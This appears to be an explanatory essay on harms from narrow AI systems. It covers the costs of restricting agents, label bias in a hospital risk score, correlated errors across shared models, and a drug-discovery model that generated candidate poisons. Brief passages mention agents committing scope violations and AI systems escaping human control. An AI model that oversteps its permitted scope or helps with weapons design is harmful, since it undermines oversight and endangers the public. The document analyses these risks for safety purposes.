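Enforced limits also make a system less useful. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools and the test would show what a real attacker could do. After its own incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which makes it harder to learn how models behave online. A travel assistant that can open only 20 approved websites will miss the best fare whenever it is on another site. If the assistant has to ask before every payment, its owner must read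 each request carefully for the check to work.

Caldwell and colleagues suggest using ScopeBench to measure this drawback. Researchers could run the same model with different controls, such as a restricted set of tools or human approval of certain actions, and compare how many violations each prevents with how much legitimate work it blocks.

How much an organization loses by restricting a general model depends on the job. A police force that wants only an urgency level for each report loses little if software rejects every other output, though it may miss an occasional useful comment, such as a note that a report seems to describe two separate crimes. A company that wants an agent to deal with whatever comes up loses much more, because the limits that would make the agent narrow would also stop it from doing much of what the company bought it for.

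## How much harm a narrow system can do

A system with a narrow task can still cause serious harm. Software can limit a language model to sending the police one of five urgency levels, but a wrong level can still delay help for someone in danger. MCAS, flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX, could only tilt part of the aircraft's tail, yet it contributed to 346 deaths.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

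Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one of the most widely used, which Government Technology names as Impact Pro.

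The study used the risk scores, health records and costs of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the hospital identified automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the share of Black patients to 46.5%.

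The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Poverty can make it hard to reach a clinic or take time off work, and distrust or discrimination can also reduce the care people receive. The algorithm therefore gave similar scores to people who needed little care and people who needed more than they got.

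A test of the algorithm's accuracy would have found nothing wrong. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it measured how well they predicted costs. Even an auditor looking for racial bias would have found almost none by comparing predicted with actual costs. An algorithm that predicts costs well everywhere gives researchers no warning that its target was badly chosen. Epic's first sepsis model also had a badly chosen target, but researchers had a warning because its accuracy fell at other hospitals.

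The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the error. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random among those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%. If it had chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score, the share would have been 26.9%.

### Replacing cost with illness

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way on different labels (the outcomes a model learns to predict). They compared the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

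| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Costs of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable by ordinary measures, but the last selects nearly twice as many Black patients as the first.

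The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested it on existing records, so the result does not show how many patients later got better care.

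Obermeyer and colleagues published a synthetic version of the hospital's data. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) used it in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* and found that extra information can make a model worse when it is trained to predict the wrong thing. They trained two models to predict costs, one with all the available information and one without past costs and demographic details. The simpler model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, and more Black patients, however many places the programme had.

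Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one spent more on care last year. Past spending helps a model predict that this patient will spend more again, even if the patient is no sicker. More generally, let *X* be the information a model already has and *Z* an extra input. Under fairly simple conditions, developers should leave *Z* out if

Cov(*Z*, cost | *X*) and Cov(*Z*, need | *X*)

have opposite signs, meaning that among patients who are alike in *X*, those with a higher *Z* tend to cost more but need less, or the reverse. The difficulty is that developers who lack a direct measure of need can't calculate the second quantity and have to reason about it.

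Even a test against the right outcome can miss the problem if it compares only averages. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The average prediction was 1.35 and the true average was 1.36. But the predictions were too low by 0.78 in a group of patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, which made up a third of the records. For the sickest 3%, the score predicted 4.3 conditions and the patients had 7.7. Predictions that were too high for healthier patients cancelled out these errors in the average.

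The high-blood-pressure group included 49% of Black patients' records, compared with 33% of White patients' records, and within that group the score underestimated Black patients' illness by more than White patients'. A model trained on chronic conditions had no detectable error in any of the groups.

Hospitals could look for such problems before they start using a tool. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends a "proxy audit" to check what the predicted quantity measures and for whom. For the care-management algorithm, this would have meant linking insurance claims to clinical records and comparing scores with illness in each group. This may not require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports a method that could identify the least biased label from 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data.

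Checking whether a model predicts what it is meant to predict is harder when nobody can observe the true outcome. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, gives the example of a British welfare agency that wanted to detect fraud but used inaccurate claims, including honest mistakes, as the label. Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts an acceptable stand-in, such as a student's grades, better than something it should not be predicting, such as race. In an admissions example, the model passed this test for gender but not for race. Passing is weak evidence, since a model could predict grades better than race and still miss what the university cares about.

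US law now requires organisations that use tools to support decisions about patient care to make reasonable, ongoing efforts to identify the risk of discrimination in those tools, according to HHS, the US health department. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola (2025) note that the deadline for compliance was May 2025, but that enforcement is politically uncertain.

The narrow task made the repair easier because developers could change one label and measure the result. But it did not keep the damage small, because a hospital that sorts all its patients with one score can repeat the same mistake thousands of times.

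### One flaw at a hundred hospitals

In a hypothetical example, 100 hospitals use a model for the same task. Each model has a 5% chance of containing a hidden flaw, and a flaw harms 200 patients at each hospital using the model before the staff discover it. The expected total is 100 × 0.05 × 200 = 1,000 harmed patients, whether each hospital has its own model or they all share one.

If the hospitals have separate models with independent flaws, about five of the models will be flawed. The chance that 20 or more are flawed, which would harm at least 4,000 patients, is about one in ten million. If the hospitals share a model, there is a 95% chance that it harms nobody and a 5% chance that it harms 20,000 patients.

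Most real cases lie between these extremes. The standard deviation of the total harm, a measure of how far it typically falls from the average, is

SD = *h* · √( *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1) · ρ] )

where *n* is the number of hospitals, *p* the chance of a flaw, *h* the number of patients a flaw harms at each hospital, and ρ the correlation between flaws at any two hospitals. Dividing *n* by the term in square brackets gives the number of independent hospitals that would spread the risk equally well:

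| Correlation (ρ) | Expected number harmed | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent hospitals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (separate models, unrelated flaws) | 1,000 | 436 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1,439 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1,000 | 2,415 | 3.3 |
| 1 (one model, identical flaws) | 1,000 | 4,359 | 1 |

A correlation of only 0.1 removes most of the protection that comes from having many hospitals.

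How widely a flawed model is used matters because a health system that can treat and compensate 1,000 people might be unable to cope with 20,000. A patient who suspects a mistake also gains little from going to another hospital that uses the same model. And if every hospital uses it, none of them stands out as unusually bad.

But sharing could also let a hundred hospitals pay for much better testing than any could afford alone. If this cut the chance of a flaw from 5% to 1%, the expected number of harmed patients would fall to 200, although a 1% chance of harming 20,000 would remain. The vendor could reduce that danger by supplying five hospitals first, so that a flaw discovered there would harm only 1,000 patients. This would work for a flaw that staff notice, but probably not for one like the care-management algorithm's.

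### Evidence of correlated errors

Researchers call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formally showing, in 2021, that a shared scoring rule can be the best choice for each organisation and still make society worse off. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes the errors of a model shared between institutions as perfectly correlated. That is true of a fixed model given identical inputs, but hospitals have different patients and records. Hundreds of hospitals use the same sepsis model, and its accuracy varies widely between them.

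The best evidence from real use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used models from the company pymetrics. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position either recommends or rejects them. Of the people who applied to ten positions, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

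Some of this homogeneity arose because 42 models each screened applicants for more than one company. But it also occurred among people assessed by different pymetrics models. The study shows that the decisions were correlated, but it did not measure whether the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs, so perhaps only some of them were errors.

Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might expect. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, studied programs that outline organs, tumours and other structures in medical images. Each program used an encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into features, followed by a small part trained for the task. Programs with the same encoder, or with two closely related ones, did well and badly on largely the same images. The correlation between their scores was 0.87 to 0.96, compared with 0.23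 to 0.68 for other pairs. By the same calculation as in the hospital example, a group of four programs with different encoders was equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent programs.

General models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time in one large collection of results. If the models had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

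Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for the same job to interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If each firm had independently picked a quarter of the applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some agreement is desirable, since good judges should all reject an unqualified applicant, but the simulation shows how little variety 20 firms might get from choosing their models separately.

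In *ClinEdge* (2026), seven clinical AI systems assessed 32 difficult patient cases, and all seven failed on 11 of them. On average, two systems got the same result, pass or fail, in 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% if their failures had been independent. The difference is modest, but all seven missed the same second fracture in one hip X-ray. Two narrow products from different companies may therefore give a hospital less of a second opinion than it thinks, especially if both are built on general models.

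Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that critics exaggerate the danger of many decision-makers sharing one algorithm. If employers have a fixed number of jobs, the same number of people will be left without one whether or not the employers share an algorithm. Even when firms share one, an applicant whom one firm rejects may be the next firm's first choice, because higher-ranked candidates have already found jobs. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and correct, because its rankings determine the outcomes directly.

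The point about fixed numbers is right for anything that is rationed, including care-management places. A biased score changes who gets a place but not how many people get one. Diagnoses aren't rationed, so if every hospital's program misses the same type of cancer, nobody else gets a correct diagnosis in exchange. The argument about detection applies more broadly, but someone still has to compare the algorithm's output with the right outcome, and few people did that for the care-management score.

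### Drug-discovery models and poisons

A narrow system that works well can also do great harm if someone misuses it. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, reported that a model they used to look for medicines had generated thousands of candidate poisons within hours. These included known chemical weapons and new compounds predicted to be at least as toxic. The researchers ran this exercise to draw attention to the risk, and they did not make any of the compounds.

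The model could not resist its operators, but it produced dangerous information. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that losing control of AI depends on general intelligence, but argues that a malicious expert who wants a biological weapon needs only a model that is strong in biology.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Researchers assessed 57 of the most advanced. Of those they considered potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source, so anyone can copy them and the developers can't withdraw them.

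The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same percentage and puts the share of leading tools with high misuse potential at 23%. If both percentages refer to the same 57 tools, about 13 had high misuse potential and 8 of those were fully open. That is few enough for a government to examine each one. But the report also cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards.

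Some developers restrict access to their tools. Google DeepMind, for example, lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, which designs proteins. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes a broader approach in which a government would identify the riskiest tools, require an assessment of each, and limit full access to researchers with relevant expertise. A milder option is to start with voluntary guidelines and risk assessments based on published literature. Restrictions can hinder beneficial research, because biological AI tools also contribute to vaccines and cancer treatments.

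Defenders of these tools can reply that someone with a list of molecules still has a lot to do before they have a weapon. Many predictions are wrong, so they have to recognise the useful ones, then obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work. A narrow tool does little to remove this substantial obstacle, because it outputs only molecules and no instructions for the other steps.

General models may reduce that obstacle. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI systems can help with weapons development substantially more than the internet alone, though larger studies need to confirm this. Research groups have also built scientific agents that review literature, design experiments and analyse data. A specialised model could therefore become more dangerous without being changed, as general models enable more people to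 use it.

Restricting only one kind of model would leave the other open to misuse. A check at a later stage can cover both. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever software designed them. DNA screening would not stop someone from making a toxic chemical, so preventing that requires separate controls on materials.

### Harms that a narrow task limits

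A narrow task limits what a system can do by itself. The care-management algorithm could not cancel anyone's treatment, and the drug-discovery model could not order chemicals. If the limits are enforced, they also make the system unlikely to escape human control, unless someone connects it to other systems that have the abilities it lacks.

Limiting a system to a narrow task restricts what the system does much more than what people do with its output. A risk score is a single number and a molecule can be written in one line of text, so the size of an output is a poor guide to the damage that could follow. A hospital can limit the damage from a risk score by giving doctors other ways to refer patients to a programme, so that a low score doesn't exclude anyone. But narrowing its own tool won't reduce the number of other hospitals that depend on the same model, or stop a stranger from misusing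 a copy.
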